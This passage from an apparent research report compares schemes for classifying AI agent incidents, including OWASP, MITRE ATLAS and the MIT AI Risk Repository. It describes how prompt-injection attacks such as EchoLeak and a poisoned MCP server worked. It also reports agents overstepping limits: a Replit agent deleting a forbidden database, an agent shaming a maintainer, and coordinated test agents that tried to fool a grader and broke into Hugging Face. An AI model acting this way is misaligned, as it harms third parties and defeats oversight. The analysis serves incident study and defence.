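How long companies keep logs determines which harms they can explain. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic and OpenAI stored nothing by default. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a deleted database, which the owner will probably notice the same day, but not a biased hiring process discovered a year later. The paper suggests longer storage where agents handle money or other sensitive matters, while acknowledging that privacy and cost set limits.

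A log may also be incomplete. Theodoro points out that tamper detection shows whether anyone has changed an entry, not whether every action produced one, and cites experiments in which agents deleted parts of their own traces. Even a complete log only helps if somebody has a reason to read it. If a worker loses a skill because an agent now does the task, the log would show the agent doing its job correctly.

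## Mapping incidents onto OWASP codes and MITRE ATLAS techniques

Once an incident is recorded, someone has to assign it to a category. The Agent Incident Registry, OWASP and MITRE each have their own categories, so comparing them requires a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme onto those of another. Researchers can also map individual incidents onto a scheme, as Kumar and colleagues did when they assigned OWASP codes to the registry's records.

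### Four kinds of match

In an exact match, a category in one scheme covers the same cases as a category in the other. This loses the least information, but categories can share a name and still cover different cases. For example, the registry and MITRE ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both use the label "realized". ATLAS applies it to techniques that attackers have used in a real incident, while the registry applies it when a real party suffered a consequence. A mapping that equated the two would count attacks that harmed nobody as cases of harm.

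*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) maps 333 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, onto ATLAS. MITRE publishes links for only 33. The researchers matched the other 300 by the attacker's general aim, such as stealing data, and labeled these matches as inferences. Two techniques with the same aim may need different defenses, so most of these matches are weak.

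Partial matches also make percentages hard to interpret. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a set of attack tests with 25 OWASP categories. The tests represent 11 categories, partly represent three and omit the other 11. One attack is enough for a category to count as represented, however many variants OWASP describes. The comparison also uses a version of OWASP's threat list that has 15 threats, while the current version has 17, so a mapping is reliable only for the versions it names.

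In a one-to-many match, one incident or category corresponds to several categories in the other scheme. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues launched OWASP's agentic Top 10, they gave EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of goal hijacking (ASI01). OWASP's incident tracker, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, also lists it under tool misuse (ASI02) and memory and context poisoning (ASI06). Three codes preserve more information than one, but they don't record which step came first or mattered most, and the incident counts three times in any total across codes. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its review of 284 attacks on agents by giving each attack exactly one class, based on its decisive mechanism, and recording its entry point, objective and impact separately.

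A missing match is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the other scheme may have a gap or the case may lie outside its subject. *SoK* (2026), which classifies the ways attackers construct prompt injections, gives a reason for each ATLAS technique that doesn't fit its classification. Tool poisoning, for example, is a way of delivering an injection, and exhausting an agent's resources is a goal. The registry's links to ATLAS are less informative because they are optional. A missing link can mean that no technique fits or that nobody looked for one.

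### The registry's OWASP mapping

Kumar and colleagues assign an OWASP code only if a record's source contains the evidence listed in the table. The last column is an interpretation of each rule's wording.

| Code | Evidence that the registry requires | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's objective, decisions or actions | Yes |
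| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges | No |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials, authorization, delegation, identity or inherited privileges | No |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, package, model, dataset, registry or update is hostile, compromised or tampered with | Yes |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code or a command runs where it should not have been able to run | No |
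| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored or retrievable context affects later reasoning, planning or tool use | No |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody injects, forges, replays, intercepts or alters a message between agents | Yes |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows | No |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and takes the consequential action | No |
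| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorized scope, including when an adversary operates it | No |

A curator had already assigned codes to many records. The team kept those codes in their original order, then applied the rules and added any further codes to the end of the list. The rules mostly use the registry's structured fields and draw on titles or notes only for evidence that the fields lack. In five records, the team overrode the result with a written decision. The first code in each list is the record's main one.

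Of the 487 records, 451 have at least one code. The team marked the other 36 as out of scope, mostly because they describe failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI. The 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Only 101 records have a single code, and the other 350 average about 2.5.

The codes for 175 records (39%) come from rules alone. This makes the mapping easy to repeat, but a wrong label in the registry can produce a wrong code. Kumar and colleagues store the origin of each code and don't present the rule-based ones as independent human judgments.

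#### Why complete coverage proves little

Every in-scope record has a code, but this doesn't show the ten codes are adequate, because a scheme with a single code for any problem involving an agent would also cover every record.

ASI10 comes fairly close to being a residual category. Its rule covers any harmful behavior outside an agent's function or authority, so it can absorb many failures that fit no other code. The registry's trigger field has an explicit "other" class, so the same catalogue appears fully classified by OWASP code but almost a quarter unclassified by trigger. The two fields record different things, so the figures need not agree, but the contrast shows how much apparent coverage depends on whether a scheme has an explicit "other" class.

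Coverage also depends on what counts as in scope. Leaving out the 36 machine failures is reasonable because OWASP wrote the codes for software agents, but with them included, coverage of the catalogue is 93%.

The records coded only ASI10 would be better evidence of whether the codes are adequate. If readers found a recurring cause in them that none of the ten codes covers, the list would need another entry. Kumar and colleagues describe the mapping as a searchable index and don't claim that the codes are adequate. They warn against using its counts to rank risks or estimate how common a mechanism is.

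### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE (2024) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS case studies describe whole attacks in these terms. For example, one from Zenity Labs shows how an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee false bank details for a supplier.

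Companies and other outsiders propose many of ATLAS's entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new submission tools that let the community suggest techniques, defenses and case studies. Sixteen organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, contributed to the project phase that ended in April 2026. Zenity, which helped develop ATLAS's agent techniques, also works on OWASP's lists, so agreement between the two schemes is not fully independent evidence.

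Each technique has a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that attackers have used it. A technique and its specific forms can have different grades. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, acquiring public AI artifacts is graded realized, but one form of it, acquiring public datasets, is graded only demonstrated. Even the lowest grade implies a successful experiment, so a thought experiment like the drone story in OWASP's threat list would not qualify for any grade.

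ATLAS has grown quickly since 2025. That year's spring release added 19 techniques for generative AI, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), and techniques for agents followed in the autumn. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the phase that ended in April 2026. *SoK* lists techniques such as poisoning an agent's tools, memory or conversation thread, and baiting agents that operate a browser. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an attacker using access to an agent to operate its tools, which may give the attacker more privileges on the system.

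The data file for release 2026.07 contains 16 tactics, including lateral movement, which MITRE added in October 2025. This tactic covers attackers moving from one part of an AI environment to another. MITRE considers agents valuable targets for it because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

The number of ATLAS techniques rose from 66 in autumn 2025 to 84 in November, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists about 101 in release 2026.05, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a security certification body, also counts 170 techniques, and 57 case studies, up from 33 in autumn 2025. It calls all 57 "real-world", although ATLAS includes demonstrations such as Zenity's. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so any count needs a release number.

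### Three incidents in both schemes

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. The attacker only had to send an email with planted instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a user's question, it could follow the instructions, gather confidential material and send it to the attacker in a hidden request, without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as a chain that got past several protections, including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.

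Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both described the same kind of leak.

MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* mentions a case of a tampered tool in which attackers used a poisoned MCP server to take users' private data. MCP servers are programs that connect agents to tools.

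The table gives OWASP's own codes where OWASP has published them. The remaining entries come from applying the registry's rules and MITRE's definitions to the facts of each case.

| Incident | Attacker | OWASP codes | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | None | ASI10 in the launch post; ASI02 also fits | None; the nearest is data destruction via AI agent tool invocation |
| EchoLeak | Researchers in a demonstration | ASI01 in the launch post; ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06 in the tracker | Indirect prompt injection; LLM response rendering |
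| Poisoned MCP server | Yes | ASI04 | AI agent tool (supply chain); exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation; possibly AI agent tool poisoning |

The poisoned server fits both schemes well, but ATLAS preserves more detail. Its supply chain entry covers the tool as a way into the victim's system, while *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers harmless tools that an attacker alters after the agent has started using them. OWASP puts both under ASI04. The distinction matters because checking tools before installation could stop a tool that was malicious from the start but not one that changes later.

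OWASP codes also leave out the order of events. In one of the registry's 2026 records, someone used an exposed release token, a credential for publishing software, to publish an unauthorized version of a package. The record fits ASI03 because of the token and ASI04 because of the package, but the codes don't show that the exposed token led to the unauthorized release.

EchoLeak maps onto a sequence of ATLAS techniques. The planted email is an indirect prompt injection. The data then leaves when the user's software displays Copilot's answer, a step ATLAS calls response rendering. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* is only a partial match because it concerns tools that can write or send something, such as an email.

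The route by which data leaves affects whether a company can detect the leak. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent, the data left from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own browsers and devices could have missed it. Both attacks are goal hijacking under OWASP's list.

#### A deletion without an adversary

The Replit deletion has no match in ATLAS. The technique *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes almost the same consequence, but it covers adversaries who invoke an agent's tool to destroy data, and the Replit case involved no adversary. Adding more techniques of this kind would not provide a match, because the definitions of all 16 tactics begin with "The adversary is".

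An analyst could ignore the technique's wording and assign it to the deletion anyway. The deletion would look like evidence that attackers use agents to destroy data, and it could affect the technique's maturity grade, which is supposed to reflect what attackers have done.

Most of the real-world harms that Wang and colleagues analyzed involved no attacker, so ATLAS alone would have no category for them.

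The Replit deletion fits two OWASP codes, but neither makes its cause clear. It fits ASI10, which covers agents that act beyond their authority, because Lemkin had forbidden the destructive command. It also fits ASI02, which requires the agent to stay within its granted privileges, because the platform allowed the command. Under the registry's rule, ASI10 also covers agents operated by criminals. Better permissions might have prevented the deletion, but they would do little about criminals who run their own agents. Neither code covers the shared database that made the command so damaging.

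The registry reduces this problem by recording the trigger separately. A search for ASI10 with "no adversary" would find failures like Replit's and exclude agents that criminals operate, but a total for ASI10 alone includes both.

### Guidance for defenders

MITRE and OWASP can reply that they built these schemes to guide defenders, not to count harm. MITRE says ATLAS's purposes include informing analysts about realistic threats, threat assessment and red teaming. OWASP describes its Top 10 as practical guidance for organizations that need to secure agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, is likewise meant to provide a common language for standards and practice guides, and it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Truong-Le and colleagues were studying malicious attacks, so they excluded ordinary model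 errors and hallucinations from their review.

ATLAS's focus on adversaries helps defenders find the steps that many attacks share, which a count of victims would not reveal. Defenders need to know these steps because an attacker who is blocked can look for another way in. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 MITRE mapped incidents involving the agent OpenClaw onto ATLAS and identified the techniques that attackers depend on.

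Some defenses against attackers also prevent accidents. A rule that an agent must get a person's confirmation before deleting data can stop an attacker who has hijacked the agent as well as an agent that has misread a query. But filtering out hidden instructions or checking for tampered tools would not have helped Lemkin, because as far as the public accounts show, the agent encountered neither.

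The reply is weaker when other people compile statistics from the codes. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, charts them by OWASP category. It also maps every entry to ATLAS, so its curator would have to leave out an accident like Replit's or file it under an attack technique.

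## Placing agent harms in the MIT AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database

Classifying an accident like Replit's requires a scheme that doesn't assume an attacker. The MIT AI Risk Repository offers one, because it collects risks of every kind, from biased decisions to weapons. The AI Incident Database also displays the repository's categories on its records.

### A synthesis of 74 frameworks

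*The AI risk repository*, a paper by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues in the journal Patterns (2026), presents 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Their longer 2024 preprint of the same name describes the method. They searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked their authors to suggest others, and followed citations in both directions. This first search produced 43 documents, and they have added more since. They copied each risk into a database with a quotation and a page number.

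Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers start with the existing classification that best suits their material, sort the cases into it, change the categories where cases don't fit, and repeat until the categories work. The team ended up with two schemes because the documents contained two kinds of category that couldn't be translated into each other. Some described causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others described narrower hazards or harms, such as misuse.

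According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the causal scheme descends from a 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, and the domain scheme extends a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. The causal scheme asks three questions:

- **Entity:** did a decision or action by a human or by an AI system cause the risk?
- **Intent:** was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
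- **Timing:** did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" value for unclear cases. The domain scheme has 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The shares below come from the preprint, written when the repository held 1,612 risks.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
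| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% |
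| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization; inequality and worse employment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. This suits a literature review, in which each entry has one source, but an incident often has several sources that disagree. For the Kiro outage, the entity would be coded as AI based on the Financial Times's account and as human based on Amazon's.

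### Three agent incidents in both schemes

The next table classifies the Replit deletion, the EchoLeak demonstration and an agent's blog post shaming a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. The Replit column gives the AI Incident Database's machine-assigned labels. The labels in the other two columns come from applying the repository's definitions to the facts of each case.

| | Replit deletion | EchoLeak | Matplotlib blog post |
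|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Domain | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Defensible alternative | Human entity, pre-deployment | AI entity; compromise of privacy | Unintentional; exposure to toxic content |

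#### Whether a deletion is intentional

The definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal counts. Replit's agent chose a destructive command, whose expected outcome is data loss. A coder who counts the agent's goal could call the deletion intentional. If only people's goals count, it was unintentional, because nobody wanted the records gone.

Both readings appear in the OECD entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, about a rental management platform. The entry has a summary with an explanation below it, both machine-written. In the summary, the agent "mistakenly deleted" the data after misinterpreting a routine task. In the explanation, the deletion is attributed to the agent's "autonomous decision to delete" the database.

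Counting only people's intentions would make coding more consistent, but the matplotlib post would be coded as unintentional unless the agent's operator had asked for it. An agent's retaliation against a critic would then get the same label as an agent's misreading of a query.

The published labels, which a language model assigned, suggest that an incident's entity and intent labels don't always describe the same party. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page counts 988 labeled incidents, of which 416 are labeled intentional. Only 281 have a human entity and eight have "other", so at least 127 of the intentional incidents must have an AI entity. Some of these may be deepfake frauds, in which the AI made the fake and a person had the intent.

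#### The agent or the person who granted access

The repository's human category includes poor design choices and improper use, so a coder who considers Replit's shared database the main cause would choose "human" for the entity. The timing could also change to pre-deployment, since Replit designed the platform before Lemkin used it. Two coders working from the same facts could therefore disagree on two of the three causal labels.

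The scheme has no option for a shared cause. The Replit deletion could be coded as "Other", which covers ambiguous cases, but that would group it with incidents about which almost nothing is known.

#### A failure or its consequence

Sources disagree about what the domains classify. Slattery and colleagues write in the 2026 abstract that the domains sort risks "by their effects", and Sidhu and colleagues call the scheme harm-oriented. But Mylius, who built the tool that labels the database's records, describes the domains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) as types of risk, not types of harm. He points out that none specifically covers physical harm, financial loss or property damage.

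The domain names mix harms with their causes. Discrimination is a harm people suffer, malicious use describes who acted and why, and lack of robustness describes what went wrong inside a system. A single incident can involve all three. In the Replit deletion, the system failure has an obvious place but the resulting harm does not, because no domain covers destroyed data or interrupted work. EchoLeak is easier to place at the top level, since the attack and the resulting leak both belong to domain 2.

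### One category for half the cases

In a usability test by La Malfa and colleagues, 26 workers tried three schemes, including an earlier version of the MIT domain scheme with 23 subdomains. They could choose "no good fit", but they placed 96.9% of the 130 risks, some generated and some from real incidents, in an MIT domain. However, 52% of their MIT classifications, or about 68, were in domain 7, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations".

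La Malfa and colleagues concluded that this catch-all made the scheme look easy to use even though its categories matched the risks poorly, and they left it out of their direct comparison. A family doctor in the study gave an example involving the wrong medication, for which the MIT scheme emphasized the technical failure and the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to patients.

The 52% figure alone is weak evidence against the scheme. All the cases were about AI agents at work, and agents often do harm by malfunctioning, so a scheme that covers every AI risk will put many of them in one category. The scheme also has only seven top-level categories. An even spread would put 14% of cases in each, and domain 7 held 3.6 times that. "Erroneous actions", the largest of the workplace taxonomy's 15 categories, holds 30.6% of the generated scenarios, 4.6 times its even share. The two samples differ,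 but the MIT scheme isn't the only one with a disproportionately large category.

La Malfa and colleagues describe the repository's scheme as one of two classifications built specifically for agentic systems, but Slattery and colleagues built it from frameworks about AI in general. Their suggested uses include introducing newcomers to AI risks and helping others develop narrower taxonomies. The breadth of domain 7 matters little to someone searching the repository, who can read the individual risks within it, but it matters more to someone counting incidents, who has only the domain label.

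The AI Incident Database's labels suggest that using subdomains doesn't solve the problem. Incident reports mostly reveal that an AI system didn't work, and 253 of the 261 incidents in domain 7 are in a single subdomain, lack of capability or robustness. That subdomain accounts for only about a third of domain 7's risks in the repository, which draws on literature that describes many ways for an AI system to be unsafe.

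Domain 7 is broad mostly because the scheme is being used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The scheme also mixes failures with consequences, which is a flaw in any use because people must choose between two correct answers. An experiment could separate these problems by asking workers to classify the same risks strictly by what was lost. If domain 7 shrank and few workers chose "no good fit", clearer instructions would be enough. If many chose it, the scheme would need new categories.

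### CSET and GMF in the AI Incident Database

Outside groups can contribute classification schemes to the AI Incident Database. Its *List of taxonomies* includes three, from MIT, CSET and the GMF project, and the contributors are responsible for them. Sidhu and colleagues think it is useful to have several schemes because they help answer different questions, but note that the database has not applied any of them to all its records.

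#### CSET's harm framework

CSET's definition of AI harm requires an entity that experienced harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behavior. The Replit deletion meets it, with SaaStr as the harmed entity. EchoLeak would count as a harm that might occur. CSET also separates tangible harm, which is observable, verifiable and definitive, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights.

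The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists the fields that annotators fill in. One field records whether someone developed or deployed the AI to perform the harm, so annotators don't have to judge the agent's own intentions. The answer is clearly no for Replit. It is also no for EchoLeak, because Microsoft didn't build Copilot to leak data. The field therefore misses cases where an attacker hijacks someone else's agent.

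The autonomy field has three levels: the system acts without simultaneous oversight, a person can observe and override it in real time, or a person decides whether to follow its advice. These levels are less clear for fast agents. PocketOS's agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. A person watching the screen could in principle have overridden it, which would put it at the second level, but would have had little chance to do so.

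Few agent incidents have CSET labels. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped a year before the Replit deletion. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications and described the framework mainly as an example of what annotation can do.

#### Goals, methods and failures

The GMF scheme covers the system's goal, the methods and technologies behind it, and the technical failure that led to harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it and can explain their reasoning. This works well for reports like Replit's, where an annotator could mark the agent's access to live data as known and its own explanation of the deletion as potential.

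However, the labels reflect an older generation of AI. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), and code generation appears only once, as a potential goal. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a technology-based scheme written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the labels would fix this but make old and new records harder to compare.

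### The MIT Incident Tracker

The MIT Incident Tracker is a separate project that uses a language model to relabel the AI Incident Database's records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives its size as 1,600 incidents. In the version Mylius describes, Claude Sonnet first summarizes an incident, lists the harms and assigns the MIT labels. A second request rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

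The MIT domains omit some harms, so Mylius added a severity scale with ten categories adapted from CSET, including physical harm, financial loss, property damage and privacy infringement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since expanded the scale to 13 categories. The Replit deletion could therefore receive a score for financial loss in addition to its label for lack of robustness, so that the consequence is recorded separately from the failure.

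The severity scores are less reliable than they look. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. Humans also disagree with each other. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be differences of opinion, which a better model could not remove.

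The team compared labels from eight models with the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity, domain and cause, several models agreed with those labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on all five schemes after changes to the prompt, but the team developed those changes on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. Only two of the incidents were from domain 7, where most agent failures fall, which is too few to show how well models classify them.

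Each model had to choose one domain per incident. The team suggests scoring each incident's relevance to all seven domains instead. If an agent malfunctioned and leaked patient records, the incident could then score highly for both privacy and system failure, and analysts could see how often the two occur together.

### AIAAIC, the OECD and 499 generative AI incidents

AIAAIC's scheme avoids mixing failures with consequences by leaving causes out. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types with 69 subcategories. Annotators can list several harms per incident and mark each as actual or potential. The Replit deletion fits "financial and business", which includes operational harm to an organization. The matplotlib post could count as reputational or psychological harm. The scheme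 can't isolate harms by agents, because the same labels would apply if a person had written the post with a chatbot's help.

The OECD monitor also allows several harm types per incident. It labels the PocketOS deletion as both economic or property harm and reputational harm, and lists businesses and consumers as the affected groups. It classifies the system's task as "content generation" and "goal-driven organisation". The second label suggests an agent, but neither indicates that the system could delete a database.

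The OECD has also designed a form for reporting incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. The OECD's mandatory criteria include the type and severity of harm and the connection between the AI system and the incident. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four resources or supplied essential details that the others lacked. The three-resource rule favors facts that databases already collect, so a newer question, such as what an agent had permission to delete, would have to qualify by supplying essential details.

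Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded harms and failures separately in 499 generative AI incidents. Their scheme has 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in four groups: design, development and evaluation, release, and use. Coders could assign each incident up to two harms and as many failure modes as applied. For example, when a lawyer submits invented cases to a court, the incident can count as both hallucination and improper use.

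But the incidents gave them little reason to create categories for actions. Only three of the 499 had code as the output, and they merged these with the text incidents. The failure mode closest to the Replit deletion is probably "failure to comply with contextual norms", which they illustrate with gibberish and parroting. Malicious use, the most common failure mode with 198 cases, mostly involves deepfakes and other generated media.

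### Facts about the agent

The table shows where each scheme records four facts that help explain harm caused by an agent. "Text" means that the fact may appear in a description or comment but has no field of its own.

| Scheme | Permissions | Tools the agent could call | Autonomy | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal and domain | None | None | None | Only entity and intent |
| CSET | Text | Text | Three levels | Whether someone built or deployed the AI to do harm; otherwise text |
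| GMF | Text | Text | Text | Technical failure, known or potential |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | None | None | None | Left out on purpose |
| OECD monitor, PocketOS entry | Text | Text | Text | Text |
| Li, Bickersteth and colleagues | None | None | None | Failure modes, including malicious use and adversarial prompting |

CSET's "AI tools and methods" field covers techniques such as neural networks and decision trees, not the email accounts or databases that an agent can use. The OECD's 88 candidate criteria included a system's level of autonomy in taking actions.

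Without these facts, a tester who retrieves every incident labeled "lack of capability or robustness" gets agents that deleted databases mixed with systems that only gave bad advice. The tester can separate them by reading each description, if the original report included the details. New fields would make the search easier, but they couldn't supply missing information, as the empty field for tool access in the Agent Incident Registry shows.

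## Harms that arise only between agents

The facts missing from these schemes, such as an agent's permissions and tools, all describe an agent working alone. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents began cooperating without anyone planning it, and about 700 of them attacked another company's systems. A complete description of each of these agents would still leave out how they came to act together.

### The Hugging Face incident

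OpenAI was testing how well its models exploit software weaknesses. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret answer called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

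*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of July 7 to 13 from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a board that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

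The agents had already worked out their flags, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of their joint work was an attempt to fool this grader. On July 10, one agent posted Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. Others hoped to learn more about the grader from Hugging Face's private data, and on July 11 hundreds switched to attacking the company. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period took part.

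The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. None of this improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

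The investigators had well over 90% of the board's messages for the period, far too much text to read themselves. They relied on summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents involved. They warn that these summaries may exaggerate how coordinated the agents were and present their reasoning too favorably.

### Coding it as one agent, one task and one action

ROGUE-AI's five-part claim works well for the Replit deletion. The table applies the same five parts to the Hugging Face incident.

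| Part | Possible entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve an ExploitGym exercise | The agents had many different tasks |
| Environment | A sandbox meant to be isolated | Other agents' messages became part of each agent's surroundings |
| Hazard | An impossible task, or a shared channel | The attack grew out of the two together |
| Action | Breaking into Hugging Face | Different agents found credentials, assigned work and ran code |
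| Harm | Unauthorized access and copied data | Nobody can divide the loss among 700 agents |

#### Coordination

The agents divided the work into "lanes" and developed rules for pausing or vetoing shared activities. The rules sometimes worked. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

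These exchanges make it hard to give the incident a single root cause. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Under ROGUE-AI's definitions, "manipulation" or "untrusted instruction" would fit the agent that gave in, and "goal overreach" would fit the agent that searched for credentials, but the codebook allows only one label per incident.

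#### Spread

A record with one date and one action also can't show how the behavior passed from agent to agent. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments through the board and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to the main coordinator. They also used a classifier to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in information about the grader, 25 as having an assignment or a share of divided work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had little time to check the labels.

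The AI Incident Database records all of this as one incident, dated July 11, and lists the systems involved. OpenAI dates the first message of this kind to May 12, during training. The company cleared the board when it rebuilt the affected service in early July, but new agents began communicating again within a day of the restart. This suggests that the conditions would have produced a board even if the agent that opened this one had never run, which an investigator looking only for that agent would miss.

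#### Responsibility across agents

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, and some of them may have supplied tools or information that the attackers used. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, according to OpenAI. None of the 1,200 agents alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered it. A scheme that classifies actions has no category for this omission.

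People's decisions matter too. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know the board existed. OpenAI also did not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. The Agent Incident Registry's field for who acted would still list only "the agent".

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

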